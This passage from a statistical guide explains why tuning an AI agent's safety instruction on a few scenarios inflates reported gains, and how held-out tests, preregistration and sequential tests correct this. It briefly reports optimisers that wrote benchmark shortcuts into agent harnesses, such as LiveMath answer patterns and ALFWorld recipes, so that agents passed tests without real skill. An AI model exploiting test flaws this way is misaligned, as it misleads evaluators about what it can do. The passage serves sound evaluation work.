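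These runs were exploratory, so Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and an analysis plan before starting a new set. They disclosed that they finished the analysis script ten minutes after the first run began, when 16 of 336 runs were done. They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight repeats of each set-up, new held-out questions, and example mistakes from a separate pool. With 16 selection questions, the final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four combinations but not in the fourth (p = 0.058).

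Hu and Tang also checked whether this happens when the starting instruction is already good, by repeating the experiment with a newer model. To see whether it affects tools that people actually use, they tested GEPA and another optimiser, MIPROv2, which proposes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. The table gives the gains in percentage points, measured on the selection set ("reported") and on the held-out questions ("real").

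| Method and task | Reported, 16 questions | Real, 16 questions | Reported, 256 questions | Real, 256 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA from a strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
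| MIPROv2 from one sentence, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 from one sentence, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These numbers undermine the validation scores that GEPA shows its users, but not its published gains, which were measured on separate test sets. The table also suggests that a small selection set can distort the reported progress without hurting the search for a good instruction. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 questions as with 256, apparently because testing each candidate on fewer questions let it try about ten times as many candidates.

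#### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tried three rules that require more evidence before keeping a rewrite, and none reliably beat keeping whatever scored best. With 16 questions, a McNemar test at the 0.05 level almost never accepted a rewrite, so using it on TREC lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement. Choosing the winner on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points worse on average, which could be chance. A Bayesian rule that used a pilot study to estimate how often rewrites help ended 2.1 points worse (p = 0.06).

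This is a bit surprising, because the Bayesian rule did help when Hu and Tang tested it on single decisions with fresh questions. They suggest that reusing the questions already makes the simple rule stricter, because once a lucky instruction is in place, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

#### A small set of untouched questions

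With 16 selection questions, the loop's own estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average, and its root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and noise, was 15.5 points. Scoring the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection removed the bias and cut the error to 5.7 points. This required 10% more runs.

That is still a large error, since the average true gain was 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. When the selection set had 256 questions, the loop's own estimate was slightly more accurate than one from 64 untouched questions. A small check like this is therefore most useful to teams that tuned on very few scenarios.

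### Agents and safety failures

Hu and Tang studied only instruction rewriting and scored only accuracy, with fixed rules for marking an answer right. They did not test agents, code or any safety outcome. They predict from their model that the bias will be larger for agents, because agents' behaviour varies from run to run, which adds noise.

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this inflation in agents. It tests the optimisers GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, which rewrite an agent's skill. A skill is a written procedure that the agent receives with every task. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, and did terminal repairs, customer service and business workflows. Each optimiser chose its changes using at most 30 tasks. With the DeepSeek model, SkillOpt and GEPA gained 3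 to 17 points on those tasks. On separate test tasks, the sixteen skills that the three optimisers produced across both models scored on average 0.1 points higher than the starting skill.

Zhou and colleagues estimated how much of the reported gain selection alone could produce by simulating each optimiser's procedure with candidates identical to the starting skill. With the DeepSeek model, the simulated gains were at least as large as those reported for SkillOpt and GEPA in 56% to 94% of simulations. Much of this was regression to the mean, because both optimisers had measured their gains against the lowest-scoring of the starting skill's two or three runs. With a randomly chosen starting score, selection alone would have matched the customer service gains only 2% to 17% of the time. But even those gains did not show up clearly on the test tasks, where one skill scored 2.7 points above the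 starting skill and the other 0.9 points below, while the starting skill's own runs differed by up to 4 points.

Zhou and colleagues also counted the tasks that only the new skill solved and those that only the old one solved. For SkillOpt and GEPA, the new skills gained 12.5% of the tasks used for selection and lost 2.7%. On the test tasks, they gained 8.9% and lost 6.9%. An optimiser that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to discard candidates that break selection tasks, so most of the losses don't show up there. The office team's table has the same pattern, with three scenarios improved and none worse, and the team shouldn't expect that to hold on other scenarios.

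Two studies give the office team some reason to think its gain is partly real. When Zhou and colleagues started SkillOpt and GEPA from a skill that said only "Solve the task.", success on business workflows rose by 18 and 19 points on the test tasks. Hu and Tang also found that much of the real gain came from the first rewrite of a bare instruction. If the office agent had no guidance about permissions before, the team's instruction was a first rewrite of this kind. But both studies measured task success, so it is a guess that safety instructions behave the same way.

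### Making a rough correction

A reviewer with the scores of all five wordings can estimate how much to discount the best one. Suppose the other four had 3, 4, 4 and 5 failures. The five wordings then average 3.4 failures in 20 runs, or 17%, and the variance of their counts is 2.3. If the runs are independent, chance alone would give a variance of about 20 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 2.8. The wordings differ by less than that, so the estimated shrinkage factor is zero and the best estimate for the chosen wording is the average, 17%. The estimated fall in the failure rate is therefore 13 points instead of 25.

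That correction may be too large, because it ignores the clustering. If only the three scenarios that failed before can fail, 6 of the 20 runs are at risk, and chance would give a variance of about 1.5. The shrinkage factor becomes (2.3 − 1.5)/2.3, or about 0.36. The chosen wording had 2.4 fewer failures than the average, so its corrected count is 3.4 − 0.36 × 2.4, or 2.5 failures in 20. That is a rate of about 13%, a fall of 17 points. Five scores are too few to measure the spread well, but under either estimate the failure rate is probably nearer 15% than 5%.

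Often a report gives only the number of candidates and the best score. The reviewer can then calculate the gain that luck alone would produce if every candidate were useless, which is roughly the best-of-K constant times the standard error of one candidate's failure rate. For a true rate of 30% and independent runs:

| Wordings tried | Expected fall with 20 runs each | Expected fall with 200 runs each |
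| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 5 points |
| 30 | 19 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 23 points | 8 points |

Subtracting 12 points from the office team's 25 leaves 13. This correction is cautious because it assumes the wordings don't differ at all in quality. In the table, adding runs reduces the bias much faster than adding candidates increases it.

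To check whether luck could explain the whole fall, a reviewer can simulate the team's procedure with wordings that change nothing, as Zhou and colleagues did. Under the Beta-Binomial model with κ = 1, the chance that at least one of five such wordings has 1 failure or none on the same ten scenarios is at most 1.4% if the average rate is 30%, and at most 5% if it is 15%. These chances are much lower than the 4% and 62% for independent runs, because scenarios that failed twice will probably fail again. So the instruction probably prevented some failures on these scenarios, but luck probably exaggerated how many.

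None of these corrections accounts for an instruction that works only on the ten scenarios. The team wrote all five wordings from the same transcripts, so overfitting to those scenarios inflates the average gain of the five as much as the gain of the best one. Hu and Tang had a similar problem when they applied the shrinkage factor to their own loops. It removed the bias on average, but the corrected gains for individual combinations of model and task ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, because errors that all the candidates share don't show up in the differences between them.

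The corrections also depend on a complete count of the attempts. Testing thirty useless wordings would produce at least one result as good as the office team's about a fifth of the time, and testing a hundred would do so more than half the time. A team can easily undercount without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone edits a sentence, looks at a few runs and edits it again, or tries a different model setting, or rewrites a scenario that seemed unfair, and later remembers only the five wordings that got a full test. The other changes count as attempts too, because each was another chance to get a good result by luck.

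Optimisers such as GEPA log every candidate, so a reviewer can count them. For manual changes, the reviewer should ask for the version history of the instruction and the scenarios, and for a list of every test the team ran, including abandoned ones. If the number of attempts in those records differs from the number in the report, the reviewer should use the larger one. Without records, the reviewer has no basis for choosing a row of the table, and the size of the reported fall means very little until the team tests the instruction on new scenarios.

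## Retesting on scenarios that played no part in the change

The office team used all ten of its scenarios to write and choose the instruction, so somebody has to write new ones for the retest. The team should have set some aside before it started.

### Building the held-out set

The team should start by specifying in writing the situations that the safety claim covers. For the office agent, these might be requests to change a company's records where the user has permitted some changes but not others. The specification should list the kinds of records, the kinds of temptation and the ways users give permission. Some scenarios should permit everything the job needs, so an agent that refuses to edit anything doesn't get a perfect score.

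The team should then group the scenarios into families that share a trap and assign whole families at random to the selection set or the held-out set. Merging duplicate customers and merging duplicate suppliers belong to the same family, because an instruction written for one will probably fix the other. Splitting by run would be much worse, because every scenario would appear in both sets. The team would then retest an instruction written to fix "Merging duplicate customer entries" on that same scenario.

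No person or model that writes the change should see the held-out scenarios, their transcripts or their individual scores. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used Meta-Harness, a program in which a model rewrites an agent's harness after reading the code, scores and transcripts of earlier attempts. For the tasks used to choose among versions of the harness, the model saw only the overall scores. With a held-out set, the overall score should be withheld too, because it guides the next edit.

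Before anyone opens the held-out set, the team should freeze the exact text of the change, the grader, the number of runs and the statistical analysis. Otherwise the team could adjust these after seeing the result and make the result look better, perhaps in good faith. For example, the agent might archive an old invoice in a held-out run, and the grader might count this as an unauthorised change. If the team then decides that archiving is harmless and amends the grader, it should still report the result from the frozen grader. It should report the amended result separately, after regrading the runs from both the original and the changed system.

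If the team set nothing aside, someone who hasn't read the instruction or the failed transcripts should write new scenarios from the same specification. Someone who knows the instruction will tend to write scenarios that it handles. The old version has to run on the new scenarios too, because they may be easier than the original ones. If the new version fails 2 of 24 runs on them and the old version fails 3 of 24, most of the apparent improvement on the original 30% failure rate comes from easier scenarios.

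Teams often try draft scenarios on the old version and keep the ones it fails, since a scenario the old version always passes can't show an improvement. This is a reasonable way to find useful scenarios, but some of those failures will have happened by chance, so the team should discard the tryout runs and rerun the old version on the kept scenarios.

### What held-out tests have found

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to rewrite the two main prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Each question came from an article, and they kept all questions on the same topic in the same set. GEPA used 24 questions on 12 topics to improve the prompts and 24 questions on 12 other topics to select the best ones. The held-out set had 500 questions on 254 topics. The score, from 0 to 1, combined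 whether the answer was right with how well the citations supported it.

On the 24 questions used to choose the new prompts, the score rose by 0.202. On the held-out questions it rose by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, with an interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The new prompts did better on 287 of the 500 questions and worse on 147. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the questions as independent although about two share each topic, but the gain is clearly real. The gain is also less than half of what the team would have reported without the held-out set. Two more attempts with different random seeds gave held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112.

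Nearly half of the winning text was a list of training questions with their answers. The list doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the new prompts gained only 0.090 on those questions, about the same as on the held-out ones. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing among a few candidates on 24 questions with a noisy grader, which is the winner's curse again. They also wrote 96 new questions about the 12 training topics, on which the gain was 0.112. Sharing topics may therefore have increased the gain slightly, although chance could account for a difference of that size.

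Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found no gain on held-out tasks from revising an agent's harness. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, into 45 for revising the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate on the test tasks rose from 63.3% to 64.5%. With GPT-5.4 it stayed at 72.1%, and with GPT-5.4 mini it fell from 54.4% to 53.0%.

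Wang and colleagues conclude that the new harnesses had overfitted to the training tasks, but their figures only weakly support this. When they improved and scored the harness on the same 89 tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose by only about 2 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there may have been little gain to lose. The retest had 68 runs per model (two runs of 34 tasks), so one run changed the success rate by about 1.5 points, and a true gain of 2 points would have been too small to detect.

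A gain can also survive a held-out test without being real. Ding and colleagues found an example in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used to improve the harness, one option was a statement that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. This option was the right answer all 21 times. Three different optimisation programs found the pattern and wrote it into the agent's instructions or code. The held-out questions had the same flaw because the test's creators had written all the questions in the same way. With its harness, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the option and 22 of the 71 that didn't.

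Something similar happened in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents fetch, clean and heat objects. The optimisers wrote recipes into the harness, such as where to look for a tomato. For the two smallest models, the new harness solved every task used in the search without calling the model at all. The harnesses also scored almost perfectly on held-out tasks, including kinds of task missing from the search. The researchers exposed the shortcuts by disabling each suspected one and scoring the harness again, which removed 89% of the ALFWorld gain on average.

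Using a separate validation set to choose among versions didn't reliably help. Across 16 combinations of model and test, it raised the held-out score in 10 and lowered it in 6.

The office sandbox could have a flaw like LiveMath's. If every scenario, including the held-out ones, used the phrase "approved by the manager" to mark permission, a system instructed to look for that phrase would pass every test but fail in an office where people write "fine, go ahead". A reviewer should list the features that all the scenarios share, change them one at a time, and rerun both versions of the system each time.

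All three studies measured task success, not harm. Safety changes might transfer better, since an agent can apply "ask before deleting" to any kind of record, or worse, since teams often write them to stop one particular failure. OpenAI's jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra applied the same idea to safety by using a held-out attacker. A reviewer should look for an equivalent test of the specific change, run on both the old and the new version.

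### Using a held-out set more than once

If the instruction does badly on the held-out set, the team will want to know why. Once the team reads those transcripts and edits the instruction in response, the scenarios become part of the selection set. Repeating this process is fine as long as the team writes new scenarios for each retest.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, ran two rounds of optimisation on hard tasks from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. In the first round, the optimiser GEPA raised the agent's success rate on one batch of tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. When the researchers added a second batch, the optimised agent succeeded in 54.5% of runs across both batches, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. GEPA had expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 103, adding lessons about particular tasks. A second round on both batches raised the success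 rate to 72.7%, but no untouched tasks remained to check that figure. The test was also small. The percentages fit 12 tasks at first and 22 after the addition, each run twice, so the drop below the original agent amounts to a single run. The researchers work for RELAI, whose own optimiser performed best.

#### Releasing only a pass or a fail

A team can safely reuse a held-out set if it learns very little from the set each time. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound on the risk. If everything the team has learned from the held-out data fits in k bits, the risk of a false result in the next test is at most 2ᵏ times the risk on fresh data, because the team could have learned at most 2ᵏ different things. A single pass or fail is one bit, so it raises a 5% risk to at most 10%. A list showing which of 30 scenarios failed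 is 30 bits, which multiplies the bound by about a billion and makes it useless.

The same counting gives a rule that works with a few dozen scenarios. Someone outside the team keeps the held-out set, runs each proposed change and answers only "pass" or "not yet". The team stops at the first pass. Another attempt can then happen only if every earlier answer was "not yet", so the team can divide its error rate among the attempts. If it divides an error rate of 0.05 among three attempts, each one needs a p-value below 0.017. On the one-sided sign-flip test, that takes six scenarios that improve and none that get worse, one more than a single attempt would need.

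#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, for answering many questions from one held-out set. In the terms used here, it works like this:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget, which is the number of times the algorithm may reveal that a result failed to hold up. Add a little random noise to the threshold.
2. For each candidate change, calculate the failure rate on the selection set and on the held-out set, without showing anyone the second figure.
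3. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold, plus some fresh noise, return the rate from the selection set. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out rate with noise added, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence an output. This keeps the analyst from learning enough about individual scenarios to fit a change to them.

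Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data in which none of the 10,000 features was related to the labels, so no predictor could be right more than half the time. Without Thresholdout, an analyst selected 500 features that seemed useful in both the training data and the held-out data, built a predictor from them and scored it on the same held-out data. The predictor appeared to be right more than 63% of the time. When Thresholdout controlled access to the held-out data, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

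That experiment had 10,000 held-out records. For a small budget B, the guarantee requires a held-out set of about this size:

n = 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

Here m is the number of questions, τ is the largest acceptable error and β is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Five wordings, an error of 10 points, a 5% risk and a budget of one require about 920,000 independent scenarios. Allowing an error of 20 points reduces that to 230,000. The formula is very conservative, and the researchers used much looser settings in their experiment. But with 30 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, the standard error is 6.5 points, so chance alone would often exceed a 4-point threshold. Thresholdout therefore suits automated tuning with many thousands of easily produced test items, rather than the work of an office team.

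#### Several finalists

Sometimes a team reaches the retest with several candidates and wants to choose among them there. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method for this called SIREN. The team first freezes its shortlist and takes a pool of test items that the tuning never used. SIREN splits the pool at random into two halves. It scores every candidate on one half and turns the scores into weights, with better candidates getting more weight:

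weight of a candidate ∝ exp(its score / temperature)

It then averages the candidates' scores on the other half using those weights. After ten random splits, it averages the ten results.

SIREN computes a confidence interval without repeating the tuning. It calculates how much each item contributed to the final estimate, both directly and by changing the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers thousands of times to measure how much the estimate would vary with a different pool.

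The researchers tested SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 open-weight models. Scoring all the finalists on the pool and reporting the best score gave results that were, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target. In one set of 44 comparisons, the best finalist's score led to the right conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt only 21 times, compared with 42 for SIREN.

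Much of this difference comes from how SIREN defines its target. At the paper's temperature of 1, SIREN weights the wordings almost equally. If the office team's five wordings failed 5%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 25% of runs on a new pool, the best would get a weight of only 22%, and SIREN would put the failure rate at about 16.5%, close to the plain average of 17%. That estimate fits a company that picks a wording almost at random better than one that ships the best. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for reporting the best finalist, and both gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases.

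A lower temperature would put most of the weight on the leading candidate. But the theory behind the interval also assumes a large pool of scenarios, and each half has only 15. SIREN makes sense with several hundred scenarios and a few serious candidates. With only dozens of scenarios, the office team should settle on one wording before the retest.

### Registering the test in advance

The office team's first 40 runs gave p-values between 0.014 and 0.25, depending on the test. To avoid choosing a test after seeing the results, the team can preregister the retest by filing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should name the two versions, the grader, the number of runs, the main outcome, the test and the result that would count as confirmation. It should also state the margin for lost work and the rule for invalid runs. Public registries such as AsPredicted accept these plans,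 though a dated message to the reviewer also works. The team can include a digital fingerprint of the scenario files to prove later that nobody changed them, without having to reveal their contents.

A register also records failures. A team that writes three held-out sets and reports only the one where the instruction passed has selected the best of several noisy results, just as it did with the five wordings.

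Preregistration relies on the data not existing yet. A language model is always available, so a team could run the retest privately, see a good result and then register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering a test on a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher finalizes the prompts using current models, registers the full plan with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and runs the test on the first qualifying model released.

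The researchers tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find, using 20 models and 11 prompt set-ups. In one task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day was lower about half the time. The researchers looked for set-ups that produced a false finding on one model and checked whether the next model released also produced it. The false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In their registered run on xAI's Grok 4.20, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

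The diary result is partly due to the low threshold for a false finding, which was 53 answers out of 100 for the later day. A model guessing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such findings would disappear in any repeat, close to the 73% observed. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as the same model did on a second measurement.

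For a researcher willing to use any of four providers, the average wait for a new model was 14.5 days. A company tied to one provider would wait longer. Testing on a new model also answers a slightly different question from the office team's, since an instruction that works on today's model may fail on the next one. The advice that Shao and colleagues tested helped one Gemini model and harmed its successor. A company that plans to upgrade anyway would benefit from finding this out before the upgrade. But testing on a new model won't detect an instruction that fits only the original scenarios, so the registered test should use new scenarios as well. If a colleague writes them and hands them over only after the team has registered its plan, the team gets much the same protection without waiting for a release.

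### When scenarios are too scarce to set aside

Small teams can fairly object that a held-out set wastes scenarios they need to find problems. If the office team had set aside four of its ten scenarios at random, there was a one-in-six chance that the four would include none of the three failing scenarios, which would have made the retest useless. There was a one-in-two chance that they would include exactly one. Each failing scenario set aside would also have left the team with one fewer failure to learn from when writing the instruction.

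Retesting is less of a burden when a team writes new scenarios for it and then adds them to the selection set, where they help with the next change. The extra runs are rarely the obstacle. Hu and Tang's check on 64 untouched questions added only 10% to the number of runs.

If the team cannot produce new scenarios, it can cross-validate the whole design procedure. It leaves out one family of scenarios, writes and chooses an instruction using the rest, and tests that instruction on the family it left out. It repeats this with each family in turn, so every scenario helps with both design and testing, but never in the same round. For example, the team would write five wordings from the invoice and supplier failures alone, choose the best on the nine remaining scenarios, and see whether it stops the agent deleting duplicate customers.

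This works only if each round repeats every step that used the scenarios. Dwork and colleagues warn that ordinary cross-validation would not have prevented the false 63%, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the features and to check the final predictor. Likewise, if the team wrote its five wordings after reading all ten sets of transcripts and cross-validated only the choice among them, the instruction would already contain what the team learned from the left-out scenarios. People can't forget transcripts they have read, so each round needs a different writer, a model with no memory of the earlier rounds, or an automatic optimiser such as GEPA, restarted from scratch.

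Repeatedly choosing among wordings also takes many runs. Trying five wordings on nine scenarios, twice each, takes 90 runs, so ten rounds take 900 before any testing. Comparing one frozen instruction with the old version on ten new scenarios, twice each, takes 40.

Cross-validation measures how well instructions written this way tend to work, not how well the one the company ships will work. If one round in five produces a bad instruction, the final one may be bad too. The rounds also share most of their scenarios, so a confidence interval that treats their results as independent will be too narrow. And if every scenario contains the phrase "approved by the manager", an instruction that relies on it will score well in every round. Cross-validation is therefore most useful for automated tuning on scenarios that take a lot of work to build. For an instruction written by a person, asking a colleague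 to write ten new scenarios is usually quicker and more informative.

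## Deciding how many new runs to make and when to stop

The office team now has to tell the colleague who is writing its held-out scenarios how many to write. The answer depends mostly on how small an improvement the team wants to be able to detect. If the true failure rates of the two versions are p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is:

runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

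The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided false alarm risk of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The formula assumes independent runs, so each run should use a different scenario.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5% | 33 |
| 30% | 15% | 118 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |
| 3.3% | 3.1% | about 120,000 |

The last row uses rates that Anthropic reported for two of its models in a sandbox test, discussed in the next section. The formula approximates the results with a bell curve, so small tests need a few more runs than it gives. With Fisher's exact test, the comparison in the first row needs about 40 runs per version.

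If the number of scenarios is fixed, the team can work backwards to the smallest difference it could detect 80% of the time. Miller gives a formula for paired comparisons in which each version answers every question K times:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

n is the number of questions, ω² is the variance of the true gap between the versions across questions, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from rerunning each version. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run of each version per question and 7.5 points with ten.

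### Planning on the first result

A retest planned around the first result is likely to be too small. For that result, a fall from 30% to 5%, the formula gives 33 runs per version, but the corrections for tuning put the true fall nearer 13 to 17 points. If the instruction really cuts the failure rate from 30% to 15%, a retest of that size has only about a 32% chance of a significant result. Medical researchers also make this mistake. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a drug that seems to cut the rate of bad outcomes by 35% in an early study. The researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm this, but the true reduction is 8%, which by the standard formula takes about 27 times as many patients to detect.

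*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures the exaggeration with the Type M (magnitude) error, which is the average size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. With 80% power it is only 1.12. The paper also discusses a study that found a 17-point difference in women's voting preferences between stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Because voters move so little during presidential campaigns, Gelman and Carlin consider a true difference of 2 points to be at the upper end of what is plausible. If the true difference were 2 points, such a study would have 6% power, and the average size of its significant estimates would be 9.7 times the true difference. About a quarter of those estimates would point in the wrong direction.

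The office team's first test was less extreme. Suppose again that the true rates are 30% and 15%. With 20 runs per version, the standard error of the difference is √((0.21 + 0.1275)/20), or 13.0 points, so the observed fall must be at least 25.5 points to be significant. That happens about 21% of the time, and the average fall in those cases is 33 points, 2.2 times the true fall of 15 points. Clinical trials have similar problems. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median trial has 13% power, and that such a trial exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9 when it reaches significance.

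These calculations depend on a guess about the true effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique in a psychology methods journal, argues that it is more useful to look at the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could be significant. With Fisher's test and 20 runs per version, it is 25 percentage points (five failures against none). Anyone who thinks the instruction reduces the failure rate by less than that can conclude, without further calculation, that a significant result from this test must overestimate the effect.

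*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, recommends planning the number of runs around the smallest difference that would change a decision. In that comparison, three runs each were too few to rank two combinations of agent and model reliably, because the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

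Gelman and Carlin object to a similar approach, planning a study around the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be even smaller. This is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to know whether an effect exists, but less so for the office company, which loses little by missing an improvement too small to change what it does.

### The retest on 40 new scenarios

The team has the budget for 40 new scenarios, each run once on each version. The results are:

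| | Passes with the instruction | Fails with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes without the instruction | 30 | 1 |
| Fails without the instruction | 6 | 3 |

Failures fell from 9 to 4, or from 22.5% to 10%. The estimated gain is 12.5 points, half the original estimate of 25 and about what the corrections for tuning predicted. The two versions had different outcomes on seven scenarios, and McNemar's exact test on those gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × 8/128, or 0.125.

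This result doesn't show that the instruction failed. If the retest happened to measure the true rates exactly, a test of this size would still reach significance only about a third of the time. To see how many scenarios the team would need, let d be the share of scenarios where the versions disagree (7/40, or 0.175) and δ the difference between the failure rates (0.125):

scenarios = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

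The team would need about 85 paired scenarios, plus a few more for the exact test. Without pairing, it would need about 133 scenarios for each version.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of whether requirements survive when one AI agent hands work to another, calculated that 144 pairs could reveal a difference of about 12 points, assuming that the versions it compared would disagree on 20% to 25% of pairs. It used a significance threshold stricter than 5% because it tested several hypotheses, and it ruled out adding samples after seeing the results.

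The new estimate is free of the winner's curse but imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 25 points. If the true gain is 8 points, the team would need about 210 scenarios rather than 85.

### Why checking as you go breaks an ordinary test

If a team has a p-value of 0.125, adding scenarios a few at a time until the p-value drops below 0.05 is a mistake. Each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck, and stopping there prevents later runs from correcting it.

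Suppose the instruction does nothing, so that each disagreement between the versions is equally likely to favor either one. A team that waits for 20 disagreements and then runs McNemar's exact test once will wrongly call the instruction better 2.1% of the time. If the team instead runs the test after every disagreement and stops at the first significant result, it will make that mistake 5.3% of the time by the twentieth disagreement. The risk keeps growing with further checks, and a team that keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result.

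The simplest approach is to fix the number of scenarios in advance and test once. But this wastes runs when the answer becomes obvious early, so statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies them to model rankings, because the error guarantees of methods that assume a fixed number of runs don't hold when people recheck a ranking as results come in.

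### Testing by betting

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses a simple test of this kind to decide whether an agent that rewrites its own instructions should keep a change. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the change does nothing:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same new scenario. If both pass or both fail, leave the wealth alone.
3. If only the new version passes, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the old version passes, multiply it by 0.5.
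4. Accept the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20.
5. If the scenarios run out first, reject the change.

If the change does nothing, the two outcomes in step 3 are equally likely, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, a team that starts with wealth of 1 and makes only these fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check its wealth after every scenario without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

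Six wins and one loss, as in the office retest, give a wealth of 1.5⁶ × 0.5, or about 5.7, which is short of the threshold of 20. If the team had planned to use PACE from the start, it could keep running scenarios and would reach 20 with four more wins and no losses. At the retest's rate of wins and disagreements, reaching 20 would take about 70 scenarios on average, counting from the first scenario, though it could take much longer. PACE tests only for improvements, so a fair comparison with a two-sided 5% test needs a threshold of 40, which takes about 85 scenarios on average.

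ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen models that repeatedly edited their own prompts. In one experiment, the models could make one large, real improvement. A simple rule that kept any edit that raised the score on 40 reused problems accepted several edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them didn't help. PACE accepted only the real improvement, but so did an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems. In a second experiment, no real improvement was available. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run and PACE accepted almost none, but a rule that rejected every edit would have done just as well. When the real improvement was smaller, about 18 points, PACE gained only 14 of those points on average.

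The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that proposes 100 useless changes could accept about five. The limit also holds only if the bets are fair, and reusing scenarios can make them unfair. Suppose a team compares the new version with 16 saved runs that the old version failed, on scenarios it fails half the time. The old version can never win a bet, and a new version with a useless instruction will win about eight by luck, raising the wealth to 25.6.

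Rerunning the old version removes that problem. Repeating one scenario would still mislead, because eight wins in eight repeats of "Clearing out old invoices" would take the wealth past 20 but show only that the instruction works on old invoices. ZayxShawn's guarantee doesn't cover how one set of problems affects later proposals, and the paper treats that as something to check by experiment.

### Allowing an inconclusive verdict

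Teams sometimes stop too early because their process allows only a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a tool with a third verdict, inconclusive. The user sets a required success rate, and the tool calculates a Wilson interval for the agent's true rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. If the requirement is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs (90%) gets an inconclusive verdict because the interval starts at 79%. With the same success rate over 200 runs, the agent just passes.

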